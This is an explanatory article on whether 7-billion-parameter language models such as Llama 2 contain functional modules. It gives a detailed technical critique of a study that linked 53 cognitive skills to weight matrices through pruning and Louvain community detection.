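# Functional modules in 7-billion-parameter language models and how tasks share them

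## The parts of a 7-billion-parameter model and what would count as a functional module

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, nearly all of which are in a few hundred large matrices. Models with about 7 billion parameters are small by the standards of 2026. They are convenient for research because several have public weights and a single graphics card can run them.

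A functional module in a 7-billion-parameter model is a group of parts that one set of skills depends on much more than other skills do. The idea comes from neuroscience, where a patient with an injury to one region of the brain may lose fluent speech but keep other abilities. For language models, it raises the questions of whether skills depend on distinct groups of parts or all draw on the same ones, and how to measure how much one part's contribution depends on another part.

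Knowing whether a model has functional modules, and which tasks use them, would help people change the model without retraining all of it. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, and if arithmetic depended on a known fifth of the weights, an engineer could train only that fifth. In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) similarly trained about a tenth of the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model to see whether that was enough to improve its mathematics. Someone editing a model to correct a fact or remove a dangerous ability also needs to know which weights to change. The same knowledge could help with compression, which makes a model smaller. In *LLM-Pruner*, Ma, Fang and Wang (2023) removed 20% of the parameters of LLaMA 7B, an early model from Meta, and after brief retraining it kept about 95% of its average score on seven tests of common-sense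 reasoning. A user who needed only translation could perhaps remove many more parameters, if translation has its own parts.

### One token through one layer

Several of the main experiments use Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023. Its embedding table turns each input token into a vector of 4,096 numbers, which 32 layers then modify in turn. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added.

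A layer has an attention stage and then a feedforward stage, with a rescaling of the vector before each. Attention moves information from one token to another. Three matrices, the query, key and value projections, each multiply the token's vector. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. A fourth matrix, the output projection, converts this average into something the model can add to the stream. All this happens in 32 parallel "heads", each with its own 128-number slice of the queries, keys and values. For one head, with $x_i$ as the rescaled vector of token $i$:

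$$a_i = W_{\text{output}}\sum_{j \le i} \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_{\text{query}}\,x_i)\cdot(W_{\text{key}}\,x_j)}{\sqrt{128}}\right) W_{\text{value}}\,x_j$$

The attention stage adds up the results of the 32 heads. (The formula leaves out one detail: the model first rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text, which is how word order enters the comparison.)

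The feedforward stage handles each token separately. Its gate and up projections both expand the 4,096 numbers to 11,008. The model passes the gate's result through a smooth function named SiLU, which is near zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. It then multiplies the two lists number by number, and the down projection shrinks the product back to 4,096:

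$$m_i = W_{\text{down}}\left[\operatorname{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x_i)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x_i)\right]$$

In this second formula, $x_i$ already includes what attention has added. Each of the 11,008 positions in the bracket is a neuron. A neuron has one row of the gate projection, one row of the up projection and one column of the down projection, for a total of 12,288 weights. The column determines the direction of what the neuron adds to the stream, and the two rows determine its size. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) gives the update for layer $l$ of Llama 2 7B as a sum, $x^{l} = x^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$.

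This gated design goes back to *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020). Older feedforward layers had two matrices and, typically, four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Shazeer added a third matrix and cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the number of parameters and the amount of computation the same. For a stream of 4,096 dimensions, that gives about 10,923 neurons, which rounds up to 11,008, the next multiple of 256. Shazeer had no explanation for why gating helped. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the newer open models with the same kind of feedforward layer.

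### Counting the parts

The model has seven projection matrices in each of its 32 layers, or 224 in total. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Savine, 2025) lists their shapes layer by layer, and multiplying each matrix's dimensions gives its parameter count.

| Part | Shape | Weights in each | How many | Weights in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value, output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 128 | 2.15 billion |
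| Gate, up, down | 4,096 × 11,008 | 45.1 million | 96 | 4.33 billion |
| Embedding table and output head | 32,000 × 4,096 | 131.1 million | 2 | 0.26 billion |

Adding a few hundred thousand rescaling weights brings the total to 6.74 billion, the figure Ma and colleagues give for LLaMA 7B. The feedforward projections hold 67% of the weights in the layers, so an experimenter who deletes layer weights at random will remove twice as many from them as from the attention projections. The model has 352,256 neurons and 1,024 attention heads.

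Not every model has square key and value matrices. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which makes these matrices smaller. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes this method, but within the Llama 2 family only the 34- and 70-billion-parameter models use it.

### Built parts, communities and functional modules

Researchers use "module" in three senses: a part that the designers built, a group of parts that the model tends to use for the same tasks, and a group of parts whose removal harms some skills but not others. A study can show that something is a module in one sense without showing that it is one in the others.

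The parts built into a model are easy to identify from its code. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) linked 53 cognitive skills to the weights of Llama 2 and called each projection matrix a module in this sense. But a boundary in the design need not be a boundary between skills. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) tested this in a toy network made of two halves with 100 neurons each. Each half received a picture of one handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not, so the halves needed to exchange no more than a single bit. On two of the three measures, the halves began to specialise in their own digits only when fewer than about 1% of the possible connections between them were present.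 At about 18%, the wiring still formed two clear halves, but there was little or no specialisation. Béna and Goodman (2025) obtained similar results with several other designs in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. Llama 2 is a very different network, but its layers all communicate through one wide stream, so there is little reason to expect its skills to be divided along the boundaries between its matrices.

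Analysts use statistics to find groups of parts that the same tasks use. One method is to build a network in which two projections have a strong link if the same tasks use both. An algorithm then looks for communities, which are groups with stronger links among themselves than to the rest. Another method is to count shared parts directly. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) does this with the neurons that 46 tasks recruit. Both methods show only which parts a task uses. A part may be active whenever the model does arithmetic and still be dispensable, because other parts carry the same information.

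The definition of a functional module rests on damage because only damaging a part of the model shows that a function depends on it. Modularity is also a matter of degree. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) calls a system functionally specialised if some function consistently uses only one part of it, and reserves "modular" for very pronounced cases, though nobody has set a threshold for "very pronounced".

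### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists' standard test for separate machinery also works for neural networks. Suppose someone removes three groups of parts from a model, one group at a time, and records how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses each time. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Group removed | Loss in arithmetic | Loss in translation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 |
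| B | 3 | 35 |
| C | 30 | 31 |

The row for group A is not enough to show that A is an arithmetic module, because arithmetic may simply be more fragile and fail first after any damage. Group B rules out that explanation, since removing it leaves arithmetic nearly untouched while translation collapses. Together, the two rows form a double dissociation. Both skills need group C, and a real model could easily contain a few groups like A and B and many like C. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes roughly this mixture. Targeted damage isolated circuits for particular language functions, but the resulting patterns of impairment were highly entangled.

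The outcome also depends on what the experimenter treats as a part. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on 11 cognitive tasks. They then tried to separate two unrelated tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and picking the stronger of two stimuli. In one type of network, removing neurons gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00. Next they searched for a rotation of the network's whole activity vector, set a block of the rotated coordinates to zero, and rotated back. The score rose to 0.37, and to 0.47 when the transformation could stretch the space as well as rotate it. The network did have modules, each a set of directions that combined many neurons.

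That matters for transformers because the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Modules could therefore exist among directions even if none are found among neurons or whole projections. Saha and colleagues report that grammar and meaning separate into different sets of directions in language models too. They scored each set by whether a sentence's nearest neighbours shared its grammar or its meaning, which is weaker evidence than damaging the model and observing what fails.

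### Ablation, pruning, overlap and the adjusted Rand index

Ablation means disabling a part of the model, or replacing its activations, to see what the model can no longer do. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 arithmetic questions correctly. The experimenter sets one attention head's output to zero for every token and asks the same questions again, and the model now gets 62 right, a drop of 18 points. If the head normally adds a large, nearly constant vector, setting its output to zero can disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to arithmetic, so some researchers substitute the head's average output instead.

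Zeroing whole projections is even cruder. Llama 2 has no bias terms, the constants that many networks add after each multiplication, so zeroing any one of a layer's gate, up or down projections makes the feedforward stage add nothing. Zeroing the value or output projection likewise makes attention add nothing. Zeroing the query or key projection makes every score equal, so each head averages equally over the tokens so far. Zeroing the seven matrices one at a time therefore produces only three different outcomes, and an experimenter who wants to distinguish gate from up needs partial damage or a replacement other than zero.

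Ablating components one at a time also misses back-ups. If removing either of two heads lowers the score by 1 point and removing both lowers it by 30, each head's contribution depends heavily on whether the other is present. This is the inter-module dependency in the second of the two questions.

Pruning removes the weights that score lowest on some measure of importance and keeps what a task seems to need. Ma and colleagues use a score that estimates how much the model's prediction error would change if a weight became zero. To a first approximation, this is the weight times the slope of the error with respect to it. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 2.0 with a slope of 0.001 scores only 0.002, so pruning removes the larger weight first. Their method removes coupled weights together because a neuron is not useful with only some of its weights. If it removes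 1,101 of a layer's 11,008 neurons, the gate, up and down projections each have a sparsity, or fraction of weights removed, of 10%.

Pruning a model separately for each task leaves one set of surviving parts per task, and overlap is the share of parts that two sets have in common. If pruning keeps 100 neurons for arithmetic and 100 for algebra, and 20 are in both sets, the overlap is 20%. The Jaccard index divides those 20 by the 180 neurons that appear in either set, which gives 0.11. Either figure has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets that each contain 80% of a model's neurons will have a Jaccard index of about 0.67, so a high index after light pruning may not mean the tasks are related.

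The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings of the same items agree, corrected for chance. It is based on the share of pairs that both groupings put together or both keep apart. Suppose a psychologist sorts six skills into two groups, with addition, algebra and geometry in one and grammar, spelling and translation in the other. An algorithm that looks only at the model's weights instead puts grammar with addition and algebra, and geometry with spelling and translation. The groupings agree on 7 of the 15 pairs, or 47%, which is less than the 52% that random groupings of the same sizes would average. The adjusted index is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for agreement at the chance level, and the algorithm scores −0.11.

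## Linking 53 skills to the weight matrices of Llama 2

Bhandari and colleagues wanted to know whether the projections of a language model fall into groups by cognitive skill, as regions of a brain partly do. They used test questions to infer which projections matter to skills such as planning or empathy, because this can't be looked up directly. Each set of questions requires certain skills, and pruning the model for that set keeps more of some projections than of others. Combining the skills each set requires with the projections kept for it connects every skill to every projection. Two projections have a strong link if they matter to the same skills.

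Bhandari and colleagues built this network for three models with 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Meta's chat version of it, and Vicuna, which other researchers made by training Llama 2 on conversations with chatbots. They posted the study in August 2025, and NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, listed it that year. The communities they found in the network, and their attempt to use those communities for fine-tuning, depend on how they built the network, and several steps in that process are open to doubt.

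### Labelling the questions

The 53 skills come from the cognitive science literature. Of these, 16 involve attention, memory and processing speed, 17 are executive functions such as planning and impulse control, 12 are language abilities and 8 are social abilities. The questions come from 174 multiple-choice datasets, including the school and university subjects of MMLU and the puzzles of BIG-bench, two large collections of tests for language models.

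Bhandari and colleagues took 100 questions from each dataset, or all of them if there were fewer. They gave each question to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, along with the full list of skills, and asked it to select the skills needed to answer it. In describing the prompt, they mention five skills per question. They then counted the answers in a table with a row for each skill and a column for each dataset. If GPT-3.5 picked reasoning for 80 of the 100 questions in a maths dataset, the entry is 80.

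Any errors in GPT-3.5's skill labels carry into every later step, and the study reports no check of the labels against human judgement. A heat map shows that the datasets fall into clusters with similar skill counts, which suggests that GPT-3.5 labelled similar questions similarly, but it could have been consistently wrong. It was also an old model by August 2025. Labels from a second model or a few human raters would have shown how much the counts depend on the labeller.

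The list fits the purpose badly in places. Echoic memory is the brief trace that a sound leaves in a listener's mind, so a written question seems unlikely to require it of a model that only reads text. The list also has separate entries for "mental flexibility" and "cognitive flexibility". A deeper problem is that these are skills a person would need. Someone answering a history question uses semantic memory, but Llama 2 may reach the same answer in a way that no psychologist's list describes.

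### How LLM-Pruner decides what to remove

For the other half of the network, Bhandari and colleagues used LLM-Pruner, a tool from Ma and colleagues, to prune the model separately for each of the 174 datasets.

The tool first finds which weights must be removed together. It starts with any unit in the network and supposes that unit is removed. A unit that received its only input from the removed one has nothing left to compute, and a unit that sent its only output there no longer has any use, so these must be removed too. The tool repeats the check for each newly removed unit until it finds no more. Everything it has found forms one coupled group.

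In a model like Llama 2 this produces three kinds of group:

- A neuron, with its 12,288 weights in the gate, up and down projections.
- An attention head, with 128 rows in each of the query, key and value projections and 128 columns in the output projection. This comes to about 2.1 million weights.
- A channel, which is one of the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. Every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it loses a row or a column.

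Block pruning removes neurons and heads, while channel pruning removes channels. Bhandari and colleagues tried both.

LLM-Pruner then scores each weight. The product of the weight and the slope of the error is only the first term of a Taylor series, a standard way of approximating a curve near a known point. A second term allows for the slope itself changing as the weight shrinks. For a weight $w$, with slope $g$ over the whole dataset and slope $g_q$ on question $q$, the score is

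$$I_w \approx \left|\,g\,w - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{q}(g_q\,w)^2\right|$$

If a weight is 0.5 and its slope is 0.02, both on the whole dataset and on each of its ten questions, the second term lowers the weight's score from 0.01 to 0.0095. Ma and colleagues add up the scores of the weights in each group and remove the groups with the lowest totals.

The original tool's developers calculated the slopes on ten short extracts from books because they wanted a smaller model that could still do a bit of everything. Bhandari and colleagues used the questions from one dataset instead, so that the surviving weights would be the ones needed for those questions. The original tool measures the error in predicting the next token. If the study kept this measure, a weight could score highly for chemistry because it helps predict the wording of chemistry questions, even if it doesn't help choose the right answer.

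Ma and colleagues' results for LLaMA 7B give some idea of how well the scores identify which parameters a model needs. Every row of the table except the first is for a version of the model with 20% of its parameters removed and no retraining. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| What the pruning removed | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on seven tests (%) |
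|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 | 63.3 |
| Heads and neurons with the lowest scores | 19.1 | 56.7 |
| Heads and neurons at random | 27.5 | 52.7 |
| Heads and neurons with the smallest weights | 582 | 42.7 |
| Channels with the lowest scores | 74.6 | 45.4 |
| Low-scoring parts of each matrix, ignoring the groups | 68,378 | 38.3 |

The last row shows why the tool uses coupled groups. Ignoring them ruined the model, and retraining did not repair it. Channel pruning did much worse than block pruning because removing a coordinate of the stream necessarily cuts into the first and last layers, which are the most sensitive to damage.

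The comparison with random removal matters more for the Llama 2 study. Three of the seven tests offer two options and the other four offer about four, so guessing would average about 36%. The model kept about three quarters of its advantage over guessing when heads and neurons were removed by score, and about three fifths when they were removed at random. The scores helped, but many heads and neurons must be close to interchangeable at this level of pruning, and small differences in score may determine which ones are kept. On one model, the scores did worse than random removal. When Ma and colleagues used them to remove 10% of ChatGLM 6B, its average accuracy was 36.5%, compared with 45.2% after random removal.

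### From pruned models to links between projections

Bhandari and colleagues next gave each projection a weight for each dataset. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in accuracy on dataset $j$ after pruning, and $f_{jk}$ the fraction of projection $k$ that survives. The weight is

$$W_{jk} = (1 - |\Delta_j|)\,f_{jk}$$

With $C$ for the table of skill counts, two matrix products give the rest of the network:

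$$A = C\,W \qquad\qquad P = A^{\top}A$$

The first product links skills to projections. For one skill and one projection, it multiplies the number of questions that need the skill by the projection's weight, dataset by dataset, and adds up the results. The second product links projections to each other by multiplying their strengths skill by skill and adding. (Reversing the order, $AA^{\top}$, links skills to each other in the same way.)

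As an invented example, suppose there are only two datasets, one of maths problems and one of questions about passages of text. GPT-3.5 assigns reasoning to 80 maths problems and 10 passage questions, and reading to 20 maths problems and 90 passage questions. Pruning for either dataset lowers accuracy by 20 points, so the first factor is 0.8 for both. Three projections keep 90%, 60% and 75% of their weights after pruning for maths, and 60%, 90% and 75% after pruning for passages.

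| | Projection 1 | Projection 2 | Projection 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for maths | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Weight for passages | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Strength for reasoning | 62.4 | 45.6 | 54.0 |
| Strength for reading | 57.6 | 74.4 | 66.0 |

The value 62.4 is 80 × 0.72 + 10 × 0.48. The link between projections 1 and 2 is 62.4 × 45.6 + 57.6 × 74.4, or 7,131. The link is 7,171 between projections 1 and 3, and 7,373 between projections 2 and 3.

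Projections 1 and 2 have opposite profiles, since maths spares one and passages spare the other, but their link is 97% as strong as the strongest of the three links. The cosine similarity of projections 1 and 2 is 0.96. This measure compares the pattern of two lists of numbers regardless of how large the numbers are, and is 1 when the patterns are identical.

This happens because every number in the calculation is positive and every projection keeps most of its weights for every dataset, so what the projections share is much larger than their differences. Subtracting each dataset's average weight, 0.60 in both cases, before multiplying would turn the link between 1 and 2 into −141 and leave the other two links at zero. The links therefore contain information about the differences, but it makes up about 2% of a link.

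Small differences between links can still be detected. Bhandari and colleagues look for communities with the Louvain algorithm, which compares each link with the strength expected from the two projections' totals, and this removes much of what the links have in common. But the network is so dense that they first thin it by spectral sparsification, a random method that preserves the overall structure and produces a somewhat different network each time. This thinning might erase differences of 2%. The real differences may be larger or smaller than those in the example, and readers can't tell which because the paper doesn't report the typical cosine similarity between two projections.

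Common skills also have a disproportionate effect on the links between projections. A skill that GPT-3.5 assigns ten times as often as another contributes about a hundred times as much, because its counts enter the second product twice. Reasoning, working memory, problem-solving and planning came up often in these datasets, so they probably dominate the links. The caption to the network diagram mentions normalised values, which could reduce the effect, but the formulas don't include normalisation.

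The accuracy factor is a stranger choice. It is the same for all projections, so it doesn't help show which of them a dataset needs and only changes how much the dataset counts overall. Bhandari and colleagues reason that when accuracy collapses, the surviving weights were evidently not enough to do the task and should count for less. That makes some sense for a dataset the model was good at. If pruning takes Llama 2 from 70% to 30% on questions with four options, the factor is 0.6. But if the model was guessing all along on another dataset and gets 25% before and after, the factor is 1. The datasets that the model cannot do at all therefore have the most influence on which projections a skill is supposed to use. Because the formula takes the absolute value of the change, a gain of 10 points also lowers the factor as much as a loss of 10.

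Bhandari and colleagues' formula more or less guarantees the negative correlation they point to between the average weight of the projections and the size of the accuracy change. The pruning ratio roughly fixes how much of the model remains after pruning, so most of the variation still possible in that average comes from the accuracy factor.

### At most 64 different profiles

The way LLM-Pruner forms its groups implies that block pruning gives certain matrices in a layer the same sparsity, though Bhandari and colleagues did not measure or discuss this. Removing 8 of a layer's 32 heads removes exactly a quarter of each of its query, key, value and output projections, so these four always have the same sparsity. The layer's gate, up and down projections also share one sparsity, because they lose the same neurons.

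The accuracy factor does not distinguish between projections either. So the four attention projections in a layer must have the same weights for every dataset, the same strengths for every skill and the same links to the rest of the network. Llama 2's 224 projections can therefore have at most 64 distinct profiles, two for each layer. If the tool worked as Ma and colleagues describe, the study could in principle separate attention from feedforward projections, and early layers from late ones, but it could not show that query projections serve different skills from value projections.

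Other pruning methods do not have this limit. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) describes a method that removes the query and key projections from a model's higher layers but keeps the value projections. Those layers no longer compare tokens, and a rescaling step corrects the size of what they add to the residual stream. The method did better than LLM-Pruner on 27 tasks and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A study that needs separate sparsities for query and value would have to start from a method like this.

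Channel pruning should leave even less to compare. All seven kinds of projection either read from or write to the residual stream, so removing 20% of the stream's coordinates removes 20% of each projection. Ma and colleagues' channel-pruned LLaMA 7B fits this, with 5.39 billion parameters, or 80% of the original 6.74 billion. All 224 projections would then have the same profile, so an algorithm would have no differences to use in sorting them into communities.

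Bhandari and colleagues report that sparsities under channel pruning follow a bell-shaped distribution. Under block pruning they found two peaks, which they attribute to the difference between attention and feedforward projections.

The paper's definition of a pruned weight may explain this. A weight counts as pruned if its individual score is below a threshold, regardless of coupled groups. Under this definition, any two projections can differ, even within one attention part. But a weight's individual score does not depend on its group, so block and channel pruning should then have produced the same distribution, and they did not. Neither reading accounts for everything in the paper.

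Bhandari uploaded models to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with descriptions that list the projections the study grouped into a community. The description of *llama_block_3_mathematical_induction_All* (KBhandari11) lists 18 projections for one community of Llama 2 7B under block pruning. All 18 are attention projections, which fits the two peaks. They come from 16 layers, and no layer contributes all four of its attention projections. Layer 10, for example, contributes key and output but not query and value.

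If those four had identical profiles, only chance could have separated them, through either the random thinning of the network or the random element in the search for communities. The communities would then be less reliable, since chance would have decided part of their membership. If the profiles did differ, the sparsities cannot be those of whole heads.

### Which layers, and which ranking?

It is also unclear whether the study left the first and last layers unpruned. In the instructions for LLM-Pruner, Ma and colleagues give an example command that removes 25% of the heads and neurons in layers 4 to 30, counting from 0, and leaves the sensitive outer layers intact. The range seems to exclude layer 30, which would make 26 layers. A quarter of the weights in these layers is 1.32 billion, and removing them from the model's 6.74 billion leaves 5.42 billion, which matches the size they report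 for the block-pruned LLaMA 7B.

Bhandari and colleagues do not say which range they used. The community in the block-pruned Llama 2 has projections from layers 4 to 30, so its range probably differed slightly from the one in the example. KBhandari11's *llama_channel_4_date_understanding_Community* lists 17 projections from layers 3 to 29 for a community under channel pruning. Bhandari and colleagues also fine-tuned random selections of projections to compare with the communities. KBhandari11's *vicuna_channel_3_human_aging_Complete_Random* lists one such selection for Vicuna, with 38 projections from layers 3 to 29.

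None of the three lists includes anything from layers 0, 1, 2 or 31. A random draw of 38 of the 224 projections would miss all four layers only about 0.4% of the time, so the network probably covered only layers 3 to 30. Those 28 layers contain 196 projections, which would have at most 56 distinct profiles under block pruning. It is unclear from the lists whether the pruner spared the outer layers or Bhandari and colleagues pruned them and then left them out of the network. This matters because a projection exempt from pruning keeps all its weights for every dataset, so it would appear essential to every skill if it stayed in the network.

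LLM-Pruner can also rank groups either within each layer or across the whole model, and this choice could change the network completely. A log on Hugging Face from someone else's pruning of Vicuna 7B has global ranking switched off. With that setting, each layer loses the same fraction of its heads and neurons for every dataset, and only which ones it loses varies. A network built from sparsities would not reflect that variation, so only the accuracy factor would differ between datasets. The sparsities in the Llama 2 study do vary between datasets, so Bhandari and colleagues presumably ranked groups across the model.

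Ranking heads and neurons in one list across the model can bias the pruning, because a head's total score is summed over 171 times as many weights as a neuron's. Unless the scores are adjusted for this, heads will mostly outrank neurons and the pruning will fall mainly on the feedforward projections. This alone could produce two peaks in the sparsities, even if the skills did not differ.

The paper and the model descriptions don't specify the range of layers, the ranking, or whether the sparsities are those of whole groups or of single weights. The pruning script would settle these three points. Bhandari and colleagues say their code is in the GitHub repository KBhandari11/LLMNeuron.

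### The comparison with random pruning

Bhandari and colleagues tested whether pruning for a dataset differs from pruning at random. Each pruned Llama 2 has a list of sparsities, one for each projection. They compressed each list into a few numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the lists vary most. They then clustered the 174 models by similarity and added a group of randomly pruned models for comparison.

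Bhandari and colleagues compared the groups using Hotelling's T-squared test, a version of the t-test for items with several measurements each. It gives the probability that two groups with the same true average would differ by as much as these do. This probability was below 0.001 for every pair of groups, including the pairs with random pruning. They conclude that the pruning captures how the model processes the information in particular datasets.

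The test supports a weaker claim, because a difference from random pruning need not reflect skills. Random pruning takes roughly the same share from every projection. Pruning by almost any score will be less even, because some layers have larger weights or steeper slopes than others regardless of the text. A pruner that used the same ten book extracts all 174 times would also differ from random pruning, even though its results would have nothing to do with skills.

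The differences between the clusters are no better as evidence, because the clustering algorithm had already grouped similar models. Such an algorithm will divide even a featureless cloud of points into parts, and a test on the same points will then find different averages for the parts. An ordinary significance test assumes that the groups were fixed before anyone looked at the data.

Most of the datasets have enough questions to split in two, so a more direct check would be to prune the model separately for each half. This would show whether two halves of a maths dataset give more similar sparsities than a maths dataset and a history dataset do. If they do not, the 174 patterns are mostly noise around a common shape. The study does not report this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the variation between datasets would reappear with other questions.

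### Shared use and influence

Even with perfect labels and clean sparsities, a link in this network would mean only that two projections survive pruning for datasets that need the same skills. That is a weaker claim than Bhandari and colleagues make when they describe the links as showing which projections "work in sync" and as uncovering interdependencies. Two projections can both be essential to arithmetic without ever affecting each other, for instance if one handles the digits and the other the layout of the question. The links also have no direction by construction, although in Llama 2 an earlier layer can influence a later one on the same token but not the reverse.

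The pruning score leaves out how weights depend on one another. The full second-order term in the Taylor series covers every pair of weights and describes how the effect of removing one changes when the other is also removed. For 6.74 billion weights, that is about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute. Ma and colleagues therefore keep only the entries that pair a weight with itself, a reasonable simplification for a tool that makes models smaller. As a result, each weight is scored as if all the others stay in place.

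Two heads that back each other up will therefore both have low scores, and the pruner may remove both. The projections they belong to then look less important for the task, although the model needs at least one of the heads to do it.

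## What the Llama 2 communities showed, and whether fine-tuning them helped

Bhandari and colleagues found communities of projections with different skill profiles in all three 7-billion-parameter models, but the skills did not group the way psychologists group them. Fine-tuning the community that best matched a dataset gave no higher accuracy than fine-tuning similar projections nearby. The different profiles are weak evidence for functional modules, because the same methods can divide a random network into communities and then show a significant difference between them.

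### How Louvain finds communities

The Louvain algorithm searches for the division of a network with the highest modularity. Modularity is the share of link strength that falls inside communities, minus the share expected there if every node kept its total strength but formed its links at random. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, introduced the algorithm and give the score as

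$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[P_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between nodes $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total strength of node $i$'s links, and $m$ is the total strength of all links. The last factor is 1 if the two nodes are in the same community and 0 if not.

In an example network of four projections, A to D, the A–B and C–D links have strength 5 and the other four links have strength 1, for a total of 14. If A and B form one community and C and D the other, 10/14 of the strength, or 71%, is inside communities. Random links would put 50% there, and the modularity is the difference, 0.21. If all six links had strength 1, the same division would score −0.17. Putting everything in one community always scores 0, and no division of a network of equal links scores higher.

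Louvain starts with every node in its own community. It goes through the nodes one by one and moves each to the neighbouring community that raises the modularity most, or leaves it in place if no move raises it. When no such moves remain, it merges each community into a single node and repeats the process on the new nodes until the modularity stops rising.

The result depends on the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes. Blondel and colleagues' early tests suggested that the order makes little difference to the final score, but very different divisions can have nearly the same score. In *Modularity and random graphs*, McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) describe networks in which deleting one link changes which division is best. Deleting a link from a network with $m$ equal links changes the best score by less than $2/m$, so the score is much more stable than the membership of the communities.

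Maximizing modularity also tends to produce communities of a particular size. Blondel and colleagues ran Louvain on a ring of 30 tight groups of five nodes, with a single link from each group to the next. The first pass found the 30 groups, but the second merged them into pairs because that gave a higher modularity. Many researchers therefore multiply the expected strength in the formula by a "resolution" parameter, with higher values producing more, smaller communities. In *Community detection in network neuroscience*, Betzel (2020) recommends trying several values because the default of 1 isn't special. The Llama 2 study mentions several resolutions in a figure caption, but its description of the method doesn't specify which ones or how they affected the communities.

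### Combining 100 runs

Louvain's results vary between runs, so Bhandari and colleagues ran it 100 times on the same network of projections. They built a co-assignment matrix showing the fraction of runs in which each pair of projections shared a community. If two projections shared a community in 80 runs, their entry is 0.8.

They then applied hierarchical clustering to this matrix. The method starts with each projection in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, producing a tree that the researcher cuts at some level to get the final communities. According to the supplement, they used Ward's method, which merges the groups that add least to the spread within clusters, but according to the figure caption they used average linkage, which merges the groups with the highest average co-assignment. The two methods can give different communities from the same matrix. They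 chose the number of communities by taking "the maximum cluster count", but a tree can be cut into as many clusters as it has projections, so they must have used another limit that they do not describe.

Combining runs is good practice. *Consensus clustering in complex networks* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2012) tested it on artificial networks of 1,000 and 5,000 nodes with built-in communities. For each of several algorithms, including Louvain, the paper combined 150 runs, and the combined division was closer to the built-in communities than the average single run. In the nerve network of a roundworm, the combined division was also more stable than the best single run for nearly every algorithm tested.

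These tests used networks that contained communities. In the Llama 2 study, all 100 runs also used the same randomly thinned network. If the thinning happened to leave a cluster of strong links among unrelated projections, most of the runs would find it and the co-assignment matrix would show a stable community. Checking for this would require thinning the original network many times and combining the results.

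### Communities in random networks

Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* how easily communities appear by chance. They considered a network of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of a link, which gives about 400 links. If the nodes are divided at random into seven equal groups, each group will contain about 8 links. But there are so many possible divisions that one of them typically has about 36 links inside each group. An algorithm that searches for high modularity will find a division close to that one, so the network will appear to have seven communities.

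Their approximate formula for the modularity of a random network with $S$ nodes and an average of $d$ links per node is

$$Q_{\text{random}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{S}}\right)\left(\frac{2}{d}\right)^{2/3}$$

The score falls as the network becomes denser. McDiarmid and Skerman give a proof that it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, and that it is exactly 0 for a network in which every pair has an equal link. Dense random networks also tend to split into only a few large communities, according to *When are networks truly modular?*

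This matters for Llama 2 because any real differences between projections may be very small. In the invented example from the previous section, two projections with opposite profiles had a link 97% as strong as the strongest one. If half the network's projections were like the first and half like the second, the correct division would have a modularity of only about 0.01. Louvain could still find it in the full network, where there is little noise. But suppose the random thinning left 196 projections with about 20 links each. A purely random network of that size would have a modularity of about 0.18. The comparison is rough, since spectral sparsification does not pick links evenly and also adjusts the strength of those it keeps, but it shows that the thinning could easily produce stronger communities than the skills do.

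Bhandari and colleagues don't report the modularity of their communities or compare them with random networks. By contrast, *Reducing the influence of intramodular connectivity in participation coefficient* (Pedersen, Omidvarnia and colleagues, 2020) reports an average modularity of 0.35 for networks from human brain scans, made up of 100 regions with about 20 links per region. The formula gives 0.17 for random networks of that size and density, so the brain networks' modularity was about twice what would be expected by chance.

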